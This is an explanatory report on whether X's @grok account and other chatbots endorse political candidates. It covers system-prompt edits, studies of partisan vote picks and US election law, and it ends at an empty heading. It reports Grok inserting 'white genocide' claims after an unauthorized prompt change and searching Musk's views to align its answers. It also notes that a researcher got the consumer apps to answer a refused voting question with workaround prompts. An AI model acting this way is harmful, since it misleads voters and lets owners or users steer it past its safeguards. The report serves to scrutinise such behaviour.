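# When a Social Platform's Own AI Account Endorses Political Candidates

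## How an AI account comes to name a candidate in public

An AI account is an account on a social network whose posts come from the network owner's own AI model and are visible to other users. The clearest example is @grok on X (formerly Twitter), which runs on Grok, a large language model (a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next). People can also use Grok in a private chat or through a connection for programmers. If someone asks Grok whom to vote for by any of these routes, it may name a candidate. That is a recommendation, regardless of who sees it. It is an endorsement only if it is public and belongs to a speaker whom readers can identify. A post by @grok is public, unlike a private chat, but most of the legal and political difficulty lies in whether the post belongs to an identifiable speaker.

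### From a tag to a public reply

A voter can write "@grok, who should I vote for?" under a candidate's post. X has allowed public questions of this kind since March 2025, according to heise online's *Grok can now also be marked in posts on X*. The voter's account must be public, because @grok is technically a normal X account that does not follow ordinary users and so cannot see protected posts, as Roboin's *Grok not replying on X?* (2026) explains. Even then, @grok may not reply. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, counted replies to about 62% of the posts that tagged @grok between August and November 2025.

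The model processes the system prompt, the company's standing instructions, before each user's message, including a voter's question. TechYes's copy of a May 2025 report by The Verge quotes the @grok prompt then in use. It called for extreme skepticism, no blind deference to "mainstream authority or media", and "truth-seeking and neutrality". It added that the results, probably those of a search, "are NOT your beliefs".

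Next, Grok can search public X posts and the live web without the user asking it to, according to X's help page. Its answer to a question about a local race may therefore depend on which voter guides, news stories and partisan posts the search returns that day. The model then writes a reply, which appears in the thread under Grok's name. Replies are often shorter than 450 characters, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025).

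Usually, hardly anyone reads an AI account's reply. Mei and colleagues sampled 41,735 exchanges with Grok and checked the replies 48 hours later. Half had 20 views or fewer, and 95% had no reposts. The mean was 147 views because a few replies were widely seen. The posts that started those threads had a median of 39,304 views. Timing explains part of the gap, since people typically tagged @grok about eight hours after the original post, when most of the attention had gone.

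The volume of requests and the reuse of replies complicate that picture. In the last week of August 2025 alone, Mei and colleagues observed more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok. Users also quote earlier Grok posts to win arguments, and the original post's view count doesn't include views of a screenshot. Requests for opinions or advice made up 12.8% of the sampled exchanges, but that category covers picnic spots and fantasy football as well as politics, so it can't be used to count voting questions.

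### Who controls the instructions

Anyone who can edit the system prompt can change all of these replies at once. Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's capabilities and dangers, told Fortune (2025) that such an edit quickly changes a model's behavior without a full update. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources alleging that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An engineer at xAI, as Grok's maker was then called, blamed an employee and said the company had reverted the change. In May, Czopek recounts, @grok answered questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

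Musk has also intervened publicly. eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* reports that when Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to correct it, and that by the next morning the answer was low fertility, a favorite theme of his. None of these episodes involved advice on whom to vote for, but the same method would work for a candidate's name. The May case suggests that one person with access could use it without the company's approval.

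After that case xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but it has done so inconsistently. In July 2025 Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, noticed that the company had blamed a run of antisemitic posts on a line of the prompt that appeared nowhere in the published history. In September 2026 SpaceXAI's public collection of prompts for the chat assistant and the @grok bot was still marked as last updated on 18 November 2025. The company had released new models in those ten months, so it had probably stopped posting changes rather than left the instructions alone. In either case, outsiders could not reliably check what instructions @grok had about elections during the 2026 campaign.

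### The private chat and the developer interface

The same model also answers users privately. A user can open a private chat from the Grok icon in X or from a button on a post. Other companies' chatbots also answer in private chats. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published the story of a self-described liberal Democrat named Taylor who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for help with strategic voting in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over the council member Nithya Raman. Claude named a candidate as directly as any public post could, but the advice went to one voter, and the public knows of it through a newspaper.

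The developer interface, or API, lets programmers send questions straight to a model, without the consumer app's settings. Researchers like it because they can ask about hundreds of races automatically, but it can also produce answers that the app would not. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo used it to ask Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 midterm races and not to hedge. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Reporting on the same study in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Сизов (2026) wrote that the consumer apps refused the question. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who leads Convovo, later got the apps to answer with simple workaround prompts, and their picks largely matched those from the API.

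So the apps do hold back, but only weakly. The @grok account differs again because it has its own prompt and length limit, and takes a thread of other people's posts as context. A result from the developer interface is evidence of the underlying model's leanings, but much weaker evidence of what the public account would post when a voter tags it.

### Who owns the network and the model

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, now owns both X and xAI, the maker of Grok. X became part of xAI in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to Social Media Today; Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) describes the same sequence. Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* that the xAI account on X announced in July that the AI business would be called SpaceXAI. Autumn news stories that mention SpaceXAI therefore refer to the company that earlier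 stories call xAI.

The parent's legal name is Space Exploration Technologies Corp. The cover of SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to investors, lists the company as a Texas corporation with shares trading on Nasdaq. So if a post by @grok is corporate speech, the parent corporation behind it has outside shareholders and is legally distinct from Musk. It is less clear which entity below the parent runs the account. X's help page still describes X and xAI as two companies that share user data with each other. The page may be out of date, or the two may survive as separate subsidiaries. The difference could matter wherever the law depends on who paid for a message.

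### The record so far

The first election dispute over Grok was about ballot deadlines rather than candidates. On 5 August 2024, the chief election officials of Michigan, Minnesota, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington sent Musk an open letter, according to AFP's *X's AI chatbot spread election misinformation, US officials say* (2024). Grok had given false information about state ballot deadlines just after Joe Biden left the presidential race, and it continued to do so for ten days. Its answers were private, because only paying subscribers could use Grok and the public account did not yet take questions. But other people shared the answers across several networks, and the officials wrote that they had reached millions of people, as Fortune (2024) reported.

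The officials wanted Grok to direct voters to CanIVote.org, a site run by the national association of secretaries of state. X chose a different official site, Vote.gov. By late August, Grok's answers about the election began by directing users there, according to *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot after states say it spread election misinformation* (Fernando, 2024). X had shown that it could add a standing notice to its answers on one kind of political question within weeks of a complaint.

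Later that year, after the November election, OpenAI head Sam Altman asked Grok who would make the better overall president. Grok named Kamala Harris, Tangermann reported on the technology site Futurism. This must have been a private chat, because public tagging was still months away, and it came too late to advise voters. As a rival of Musk's, Altman had an obvious interest in publicizing the answer.

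The episode closest to an endorsement came on 4 November 2025, when several states and New York City voted. An X account called Insider Wire posted a screenshot in which Grok, given a sample Virginia ballot, recommended Democrats in every race. MRC Free Speech America, a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as bias in technology companies, then uploaded sample ballots from Virginia, New Jersey and New York City. Each time, its staff asked, "Hey Grok, who should I vote for?" and requested a name and party. Grok recommended Abigail Spanberger for governor of Virginia, along with the Democrats for lieutenant governor, attorney general and some local offices, and no Republicans. Its "non-partisan recommendation" for six New York races was Zohran Mamdani for mayor and five other Democratic nominees.

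This evidence is limited. The group reported asking one question per ballot, with no repeats, and the request for a name and party pushed Grok toward a pick. A writer at PJ Media (2025), also a conservative outlet, tried the same thing that day and got no specific candidate for Virginia or New York, though Grok did recommend a yes vote on Proposition 50, California's redistricting measure. Several people reproduced the behavior, but it was not consistent. The documentation comes from conservative outlets and influencers who had every reason to publish striking answers, and nobody published a count of how often Grok declined.

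Neither outlet states which route it used. The answers look like they came from private chats, because MRC's included long source lists, in which Wikipedia appeared six times for Virginia alone, and PJ Media's included a mock ballot. A public @grok reply has little room for either. If that inference is right, the best-known case of Grok "endorsing" candidates consisted of private recommendations that users then made public.

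In 2026, complaints about Grok on X again began with voting procedure. In February, Pressing Issues' *How Grok's Demons Are Already Haunting the 2026 Election* (2026), an advocacy piece, described confident wrong answers to basic questions about voting. On the eve of the midterms, McQue (2026) reported for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were also recommending candidates. The documented recommendations from that year, including Claude's for Bass and the Convovo picks, came through private chats and the developer interface. No well-documented public post shows @grok recommending a candidate in the 2026 elections.

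### Has any AI account endorsed on its own?

There is no known case of an AI account endorsing a candidate unprompted, or of a network's owner declaring that its AI account will endorse candidates as a matter of policy. X's help page lists keeping Grok "politically unbiased" among the purposes for which it uses people's data. The nearest precedent for unrequested political content came in May 2025, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in replies to users who had asked about something else.

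The absence of reported endorsements is stronger evidence against standalone posts than against replies to individual voters. A standalone endorsement would be hard to miss. A marketing video that the Grok account posted on 27 August 2025 drew more than 78 million views, according to Mei and colleagues, so the company can reach a very large audience through the account. A reply to a single voter is much easier to miss. Users tag @grok millions of times in a busy week and its replies get a median of 20 views, so it could have named candidates many times without a reporter noticing, and it would be surprising if it never had.

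Comparable accounts on other platforms are harder to identify. The AI company Perplexity also answers questions publicly on X, and Indicator cites an estimate of almost 1.4 million fact-checking requests to Perplexity and Grok between March and September 2025. But Perplexity does not own X, so its posts raise no question about a platform favoring a candidate. Brookings found newer chatbots on several conservative social networks. These chatbots, and Meta AI on Threads, count as AI accounts only if they post where other users can read them.

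### Musk's politics and Grok's posts

Musk endorses candidates on the network his company owns, but in his own posts rather than @grok's. In October 2026 he posted "Vote for @KenPaxtonTX today" in support of the Republican in the Texas Senate race. He had already given more than $150 million to a political action committee backing Paxton, according to WTKG's *Musk Endorses Paxton In Texas Senate Race* (2026). Political Wire's *Elon Musk Scrubs Posts After Election Disaster* (2026) cites a New Republic report that he spent $474 million on Republican campaigns. On election day he posted "Vote red today!" and later deleted it. Grok's answers favoring Harris in 2024 and Virginia's Democrats in 2025 directly contradicted his politics.

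Musk's views have also entered Grok's answers without his stepping in to correct them. In July 2025 xAI admitted that when a user asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it would search for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject to align its answer with the company. An endorsement by Musk on X is the kind of text such a search would find. Willison traced the fix to the prompt, where xAI had added a line requiring responses to come from independent analysis, which the company can remove as easily as it added it.

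## Which candidates the models recommend, and why

The clearest evidence that Grok's voting advice favors Republicans is its 92% Republican figure in Convovo's forced-choice test of October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol leaned even more heavily toward the Democrats on the same test. Both models also refused hundreds of times, and follow-up runs suggest that their leans have different causes.

### What Convovo found

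Convovo ran the test from New York on 21 October, thirteen days before the midterms, through each company's developer interface. The main sample covered 479 races for Congress and governor. The researchers named the race, such as a particular state's Senate election, but not the candidates or parties. They asked each model whom to vote for and told it to give one name, not to evade the question or list both sides without deciding. The models could search the web before answering.

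The researchers asked each question three times, since a language model can answer identical questions differently. They coded the answers by their opening words and checked unclear ones by hand. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, worked out the main totals from Convovo's public data, and the smaller numbers here follow by subtraction:

| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
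| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Independent or other candidate | 13 | 24 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

Among answers that named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97.4% of the time (1,082 of 1,111) and Grok chose the Republican 91.7% of the time (952 of 1,038). These are the published percentages, and they fall to 75% and 66% when all answers are counted. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the two models agreed in fewer than one race in ten.

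A voter with settled priorities might reasonably choose the same party in every race. But Convovo's prompt gave no priorities, so the models had to get them from their training, hidden instructions or whatever they read. Their searches differed in ways that fit their picks. GPT more often looked up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok tended to look up immigration, taxes, energy and crime. GPT sometimes researched only the Democrat. Grok compared the two candidates more often, and it was more likely to switch to the Democrat when the Republican had a major controversy.

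The models also used different sources. Grok cited X 41% of the time, a conservative Christian voter guide 39% of the time, and the site of the conservative group Turning Point Action 23% of the time. It also cited nonpartisan references such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied mostly on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Some of the outlets it used have content partnerships with OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026), so commercial deals may affect what information a model uses about a candidate.

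### What happens without search

To find out where the leans came from, Convovo turned search off. Without search, a model has only the text of the request and its weights, the numbers set during training that store what it has learned. In a pilot of 30 races, GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times, chose a Republican once and refused five times. Grok refused 27 times and chose the Democrat in the other three races. According to Parikh, as quoted by Begeek, GPT's decision is largely in the weights already, while Grok's depends mainly on its search pattern, search terms and sources.

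The pilot supports that reading well for GPT, which picked Democrats at about the same rate with and without search. The evidence is weaker for Grok. A refusal doesn't show which way the model would have leaned if it had answered, and three picks are too few to establish an underlying Democratic lean.

A model without search might also refuse because it lacks information about who is running. Convovo's larger follow-up addressed this by supplying the candidates' names and parties. Grok still refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, as 林 reports, and GPT did so in only 43. Missing names therefore can't explain most of Grok's refusals, although Grok may still have had too little information about the candidates.

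Unlike in the main test, however, the models in this run could not search, and the question gave two candidates' names and party labels rather than just the race. Those names and labels may make a request look more partisan and so trigger a refusal. A run that supplied the names and allowed search would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of losing search.

Even if search drives Grok's picks, its maker's training choices still matter, because the model learned in training how to write search queries and select which results to use. Two models with the same search engine will retrieve different pages if one looks up crime and the other looks up abortion.

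The system prompt is harder to assess. Convovo added none of its own, yet each Grok request contained about 1,240 extra input tokens (the word fragments a model processes), enough for several hundred words of instructions. The researchers could neither read nor remove this text. It may be harmless, since a model needs directions for using a search tool, but it could also include guidance on which sources to trust.

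A direct instruction to favor Republicans seems unlikely. Without search, Grok refused almost every request and picked only Democrats in the pilot, which it probably wouldn't have done if it had been told to favor Republicans. This argument assumes that the same hidden text accompanied the requests without search. An instruction about how to search, or which sources to prefer, would be consistent with all of Convovo's results.

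### How much carries over to the apps

The consumer apps had refused Convovo's question, and OpenAI told reporters that the test did not reflect the usual experience of ChatGPT. Researchers at Princeton measured that experience more directly. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) describes how they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine during the last four days before the midterms. A browser extension sent questions through the participants' own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. A typical question named the voter's main concern, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for in the state's Senate race.

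ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers to such questions. When Convovo told GPT-6.1 Sol not to hedge, it named someone in 78% of its answers. The 78% figure is therefore a very poor estimate of how often ChatGPT recommends a candidate to ordinary users, though the forced-choice answers can still show which candidate the model would name.

Both outright recommendations occurred when memory was on. In one example, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off and a recommendation of the Democratic candidate with it on. Across all the election questions, memory moved answers slightly toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. The Algorithms+Elections Project calls these results preliminary. It used two AI judges to rate the slant of each answer, so the measured shift depends on their judgment.

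The Princeton team tested only ChatGPT, but trackers of consumer chatbots found that Grok leaned Republican on less forceful questions too. Voting Monitor's *Michigan U.S. Senate Race 2026* measures daily how eight consumer models describe the candidates. On 1 November, one Grok model favored the Republican, Mike Rogers, by 12.5 points, while the chatbots overall put the Democrat, Abdul El-Sayed, ahead by about 51% to 45%. Alaska News' *AI chatbots are weighing in on Senate races from Alaska to Maine* (2026) followed four chatbots in six Senate races for two months and also found that Grok leaned Republican. The chatbots agreed on health care, but their answers on prices varied.

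The wording of a question also affects what Grok reads. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same open question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days before the election, and recorded more than 15,750 answers. Grok searched for candidates, issues and voting procedures, and it used the New York Times more than any other news outlet.

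This is consistent with Convovo, because a newspaper can rank first among news outlets even if many of the other sources are voter guides and X posts. But it makes it unlikely that Grok reads only conservative sources. When told to give one name, Grok probably finds pages that already recommend one, and campaign groups publish voter guides to recommend candidates.

### When the voter states a view

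Grok leaned Republican when the voter told it nothing about their politics. The AI Voting Advice Project's *LLMs as voting advice machines*, an undated comparison of twelve models, tested simulated voters who did describe their politics. They did so in one of six ways, such as being "socially and economically liberal" or agreeing with Republicans on the issues but disliking their methods. They then asked whether to vote for a Democrat or a Republican. The models were allowed to refuse.

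Grok 4.1 Fast refused least often, in 6.7% of its answers, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused most often, in 91.7%. Across all twelve models, 51.4% of 1,440 answers were refusals. Grok recommended Democrats in 45.0% of its answers and Republicans in 48.3%, close to the even split among the simulated voters. None of the 700 recommendations from the twelve models went against the voter's stated leaning. Grok's willingness to answer is therefore weak evidence of partisanship, and any recommendation given to a voter who states an ideology will probably match it.

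A model that usually refuses to recommend candidates can still favor one party. Gemini 3 Flash recommended Democrats in 8.3% of its answers and Republicans in none.

Matching voters to candidates is harder when several parties could fit. For *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) ran a much larger experiment during the last week of Japan's February 2026 election. They sent 36,300 simulated voter profiles to five models through the developer interface, with search on, and asked each model to choose one of eleven parties. The profiles varied by gender, region and urban or rural residence. Most included a left-leaning or right-leaning opinion on one of twelve issues, and the rest included no opinion and served as a control.

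Stated opinions affected the recommendations far more than demographics did. The largest shifts from a stated opinion were 50 to 98 percentage points in a party's share of recommendations, whereas demographic differences shifted it by 0.5 to 7 points. Left-leaning opinions made all five models more likely to recommend the Japanese Communist Party, even though other parties, including the Social Democrats, held equally left-leaning positions on the same issues. In the version of Grok 4.1 Fast that searched both the web and X, opposition to amending the constitution raised the probability of a Communist recommendation by 98 points.

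Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the sources the models could access. The Communist Party keeps its website and newspaper open, while major Japanese news outlets block the programs that collect pages for AI systems. The party's site was among the most-cited sources, and models sometimes classified party pages as journalism.

Their follow-up weakens this explanation. When they repeated the test without search after the election, the preference for the Communists remained, though it shrank substantially in GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the newer Grok 4.20, a left-leaning opinion raised the probability of a Communist recommendation by 46 percentage points with search and 40 without. The party's open archive may also have entered the training data, in which case the explanation would still be partly right, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

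Web search reversed how Grok 4.20 responded to right-leaning voters. A right-leaning opinion made it 29 points more likely to recommend the governing Liberal Democratic Party with search off, but 33 points less likely with search on. Each condition had only 100 simulated voters, and the models could already find the election result online when they were tested. Even so, the reversal shows how much web access can change the same model's recommendations.

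When Miyazaki and Hall added X to Grok's search, its recommendations in Japan moved slightly left overall. The Liberal Democrats lost 1.4 points and the Communists 1.0, while Reiwa Shinsengumi, a left-wing party, gained 1.9. This result bears on the assumption that posts on X pull Grok to the right in the United States. X's effect on American recommendations could be quite different, but its direction needs testing in each country.

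Without search, Grok 4.1 Fast almost never refused in the Japanese test and Grok 4.20 never did, even though the prompt listed the parties by name. Grok therefore doesn't always refuse when it can't search, and Grok 4.7's refusals in the American test must come from a change in the model or from something particular to that question.

Claude's behavior in Japan helps explain the advice it gave Taylor about the Los Angeles mayoral race. Without search, Claude Opus 4.6 refused every simulated voter who gave no opinion but none who gave one. Taylor had given Claude a goal, which, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, was to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican who seemed likely to reach the second round. A chatbot that won't choose a candidate for a voter who gives no opinion may readily choose one for a voter who explains what they want.

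The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was more critical of such advice. Before the October 2025 parliamentary election, it compared four chatbots with two established online voting aids, Kieskompas and StemWijzer. The four included ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). The authority's *AP warns* (2025) reports that the top match was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and that the share exceeded 80% for one chatbot.

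The PVV came first about 30% of the time and GroenLinks-PvdA about 25%. Several other parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came first, even for voters whose positions matched theirs perfectly (University of Amsterdam, 2025). The authority blamed the way chatbots work and did not accuse the companies of deliberate bias (The Jakarta Post, 2025).

The Dutch error pulls voters on the left toward one prominent party and voters on the right toward another, without favoring either side overall. The Japanese models similarly chose the Communists over similar alternatives. American tests can't detect this problem when they offer only two parties. The problem could reappear in a primary, where several candidates from the same party hold similar positions and the best-known one may benefit.

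### Why Grok's picks changed sides

On 4 November 2025, Grok recommended Democrats to people who uploaded sample ballots. Less than a year later, nine out of ten of its major-party picks for Convovo were Republicans. These results are compatible because the tests differed in almost every way.

First, the model had changed. Miyazaki and Hall date the release of Grok 4.1 Fast to 19 November 2025, so the ballot answers probably came from an older model than any in the studies above. Convovo tested a much newer one. Companies also alter models without announcing it. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to twelve models almost daily from July to November 2024. They found gradual drift and sudden shifts, some with no known explanation.

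Grok's sources had also changed. Itepeatedly cited Wikipedia for the Virginia ballot, but in October 2026 it often used conservative voter guides. If Parikh is right that search determines Grok's picks, this difference alone could reverse a recommendation. The change could have happened without any decision by Musk or his company, because campaign groups publish new guides for each election and the midterms included hundreds of races for them to cover. But a change in training or in hidden instructions could also have led Grok to use those guides.

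The questions were different. The 2025 users supplied a whole ballot, while Convovo gave only the name of one race and prohibited hedging. PJ Media got less definite answers for Virginia and New York, which suggests that wording or chance can affect the answer even on the same day.

The access method also differed, since the ballot answers apparently came from private chats and Convovo used the developer interface. The ballot answers covered Virginia, New Jersey and New York City, which all lean Democratic, so a model that favors likely winners would have picked Democrats there without any preference for the party. Convovo's 479 races, by contrast, covered the whole country, so a preference for likely winners can't explain a 92% Republican share.

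The 2025 case also rests on much less evidence, a handful of screenshots and three ballots, whereas Convovo recorded 1,437 Grok answers, including refusals. The October 2026 lean is therefore much better established, at least for that model, prompt and route. Nobody has run both versions of Grok on the same races with the same question, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from the model and how much from its sources.

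None of these studies tested the public @grok account, which also takes the thread as input, including any partisan argument in it. If Grok's picks depend as heavily on sources as the Convovo runs suggest, two voters who tag it about the same race could get different recommendations on the same day.

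## What counts as an endorsement, and whose speech it is

When @grok names a candidate in reply to a voter, perhaps no employee chose the name. The reply can urge a vote in terms that US election law recognizes, even if it has no obvious speaker. Campaign-finance law has a fairly settled test for whether the words urge a vote, but whose speech they are is mostly a constitutional question that courts have barely begun to answer.

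### Words that urge a vote

Express advocacy is the US legal term for words that clearly urge the election or defeat of an identified candidate. It comes from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), a Supreme Court case about limits on campaign money. The justices worried that a vague spending law would cover ordinary discussion of politics, so they limited part of it to messages with explicit words of advocacy. A Federal Election Commission notice quotes the examples in the opinion's footnote 52, including "vote for," "elect," "support," "defeat" and "reject."

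The FEC's definition of express advocacy, 11 CFR 100.22, has two parts. Paragraph (a) covers phrases like those in *Buckley*, along with slogans and single words that "in context can have no other reasonable meaning" than to urge a vote for or against someone. One example is "Nixon's the One." Paragraph (b) covers messages without such phrases if a reasonable person could read them only as advocacy, taking limited account of outside events such as how close the election is. The electoral part must be unmistakable, and reasonable people must be unable to disagree that the message encourages a vote rather than some other action.

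A message that avoids the word "vote" may still count as an endorsement, because two federal appeals courts upheld paragraph (b) in 2012 and 2013. Some groups, including the Christian Coalition, a conservative religious group, had argued that only explicit words could count. The Coalition took that position when the FEC sued it over voter guides and other communications, according to the Federalist Society's *Free Speech and the Christian Coalition Case*.

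These rules cover candidates for federal office, so Grok's 2025 picks of Abigail Spanberger and Zohran Mamdani would have raised questions of state and local law instead, even as public posts. The definition of express advocacy depends on a message's meaning, not the size of its audience, so "Vote for A" in a private chat can be express advocacy without being an endorsement.

### Five posts

Suppose A and B are running for the Senate, and @grok posts "Vote for A" without anyone asking. The post is express advocacy under paragraph (a), which does not require that a human chose the words.

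A public reply has to be read with its question. Suppose a user asks "who should I vote for?" and @grok answers with only A's name. The regulation allows for single words read in context, and it is hard to see what the name could mean there except "vote for A". The same reply to "who will win?" would be a forecast.

Adding "this isn't an endorsement" or "do your own research" probably wouldn't keep a post from counting as an endorsement. In 1978 Massachusetts Citizens for Life, an anti-abortion group, distributed a flyer that encouraged readers to vote "pro-life" and marked each candidate as supporting or opposing its views, according to the Federalist Society's summary of the case. The flyer also carried a disclaimer that it endorsed no particular candidate. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1986 that the flyer was express advocacy despite the disclaimer, because it effectively told readers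 to vote for the people named. The group still won the case, because the Court also held that Congress could not ban such spending by a nonprofit of its kind.

"Given your stated views, A fits best" is the hardest of the five to classify. The reply matches a candidate to views the user supplied, much as the Dutch voting aid StemWijzer does, whereas the flyer specified which views should decide readers' votes. The reply would be information if the user had asked which candidate was closer to them on taxes, but most people would take it as advice if the user had asked whom to vote for. The company would still have a real defense, because paragraph (b) applies only where reasonable minds could not differ, and the condition "given your stated views" gives them a reason to differ. Other readers of the thread, who may hold the opposite views, have even less reason to think the post urges them to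 do anything.

A factual comparison that favors candidate A is much safer. The U.S. Supreme Court case *FEC v. Wisconsin Right to Life, Inc.* (2007) concerned broadcast ads that named senators before an election and urged viewers to contact them about judicial nominations. The ads fell outside the restriction at issue because people could reasonably read them as something other than an appeal to vote. Courts have given voter guides similar protection. The FEC once required corporate guides to be nonpartisan, which meant they could describe candidates' positions but not give the publisher's opinion of the issues. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that rule as a restriction on issue advocacy.

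An AI account can influence voters without express advocacy through the issues it covers. In Convovo's test, GPT tended to research health care and abortion, while Grok tended to research immigration and crime. An accurate comparison of candidates on either set of issues could favor one party.

In a ranking, the heading matters most. A list that puts A above B urges a vote for A if it is headed "Senate candidates, by who most deserves your vote," but not if it is headed "Senate candidates, by years in office." Rankings by "integrity" or "fitness for office" fall in between because they praise A without mentioning the election. Such a list might meet paragraph (b) if posted the day before the vote, but a reader could also take it as an assessment of character. The Massachusetts flyer is of limited help here because it combined its ratings with an instruction to vote.

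### The user, nobody or the company

The EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that a chatbot's output can reflect its users' instructions as well as its makers' choices. This applies when a user tags @grok and tells it to write a post urging people to vote for A. But when a user asks whom to vote for, the part that matters, the candidate's name, comes from the model. A user who later posts a screenshot of the answer with approval has made a statement of their own, and the Virginia ballot answers of 2025 probably reached the public that way.

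An AI account's endorsement may be nobody's speech. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* describes a 2021 article by the AI researchers Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, which argues that a language model assembles likely sequences of words with no intention to communicate, so its output isn't speech even if readers find it meaningful. Lawyers can cite *Miles*, a case about a talking cat named Blackie, for a similar conclusion. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* reports that the judges doubted that a cat had free-speech rights and joked that Blackie could in any case speak for himself.

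A person may still be responsible for an AI's output even if the AI itself is not a speaker. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that when a person uses an AI agent to access a computer, the federal hacking law treats the person, not the agent, as the one gaining access. Techdirt, a technology policy blog, noted that the hard part is working out which person that is.

For @grok, the company seems the natural speaker, since it owns the account, writes the standing instructions and publishes the replies under its product's name. But several corporate entities share that role. The City of Baltimore's *Complaint* (2026), filed over Grok in March under the city's consumer protection ordinance, named X Corp., two xAI companies and SpaceX. A plaintiff can sue them all and let the court decide which are responsible, but someone claiming a right to speak would have to say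 which of them was speaking.

### The case for company speech

A company defending an AI endorsement would probably argue that corporations may speak about elections, that choosing what to publish is a form of expression, and that a model's output reflects its maker's choices. If all three claims are right, the post is the company's own political speech, which the First Amendment protects about as strongly as it protects any speech.

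In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down the federal ban on independent corporate spending to support or oppose candidates. The case concerned a nonprofit's film about Hillary Clinton, but the holding also covers business corporations. The Court left in place the ban on corporate contributions to candidates and upheld disclosure rules. So SpaceX may say "vote for A" in a press release, and there is no obvious reason why it should lose that right by using a social media account.

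The second step rests on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which concerned Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined the laws' full range of applications. But the majority explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. It did not decide whether this is also true of feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

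Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but raised a doubt that bears directly on Grok. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a large language model decides which posts those are. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for three justices, raised a similar question about decisions that even a system's programmers can't explain.

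*Moody* only partly fits an AI account. Writing a sentence is normally more expressive than choosing where to display someone else's, which favors the company. But every post in *Moody* could have had a human author, even if software arranged the feed. A reply from @grok may have no human author, and the decision to publish it may also be automatic.

Lower courts disagree on how far *Moody* extends even to ordinary feeds. In August 2026 a federal district court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. Techdirt's blog post *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is scathing about the ruling, summarizes it as protecting the removal of posts but not their promotion to users. If automated promotion of a human's post isn't the platform's speech, a reply that software wrote and published looks harder to defend under *Moody*.

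xAI, which makes Grok, has stated the third step most fully. In April 2026 it sued to block a Colorado law on discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act," according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), and cited both *Moody* and *303 Creative v. Elenis*, in which the Supreme Court sided with a designer who refused to make websites for same-sex weddings. *xAI sues to enjoin Colorado's AI Act before June 30 effective date*, a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, explains xAI's objection that the state would force it to alter Grok's training, system prompts and outputs. In the passages quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, xAI treats the model's answers as its own messages.

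The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, supported the suit and described Grok's output as following xAI's "mission and viewpoint." According to Law360's case page, *X. AI LLC v. Weiser* (2026), Colorado's attorney general agreed on 27 April to pause enforcement while legislators considered replacing the law. No judge had needed to decide by then whether Cato's description was true.

### When nobody chose the answer

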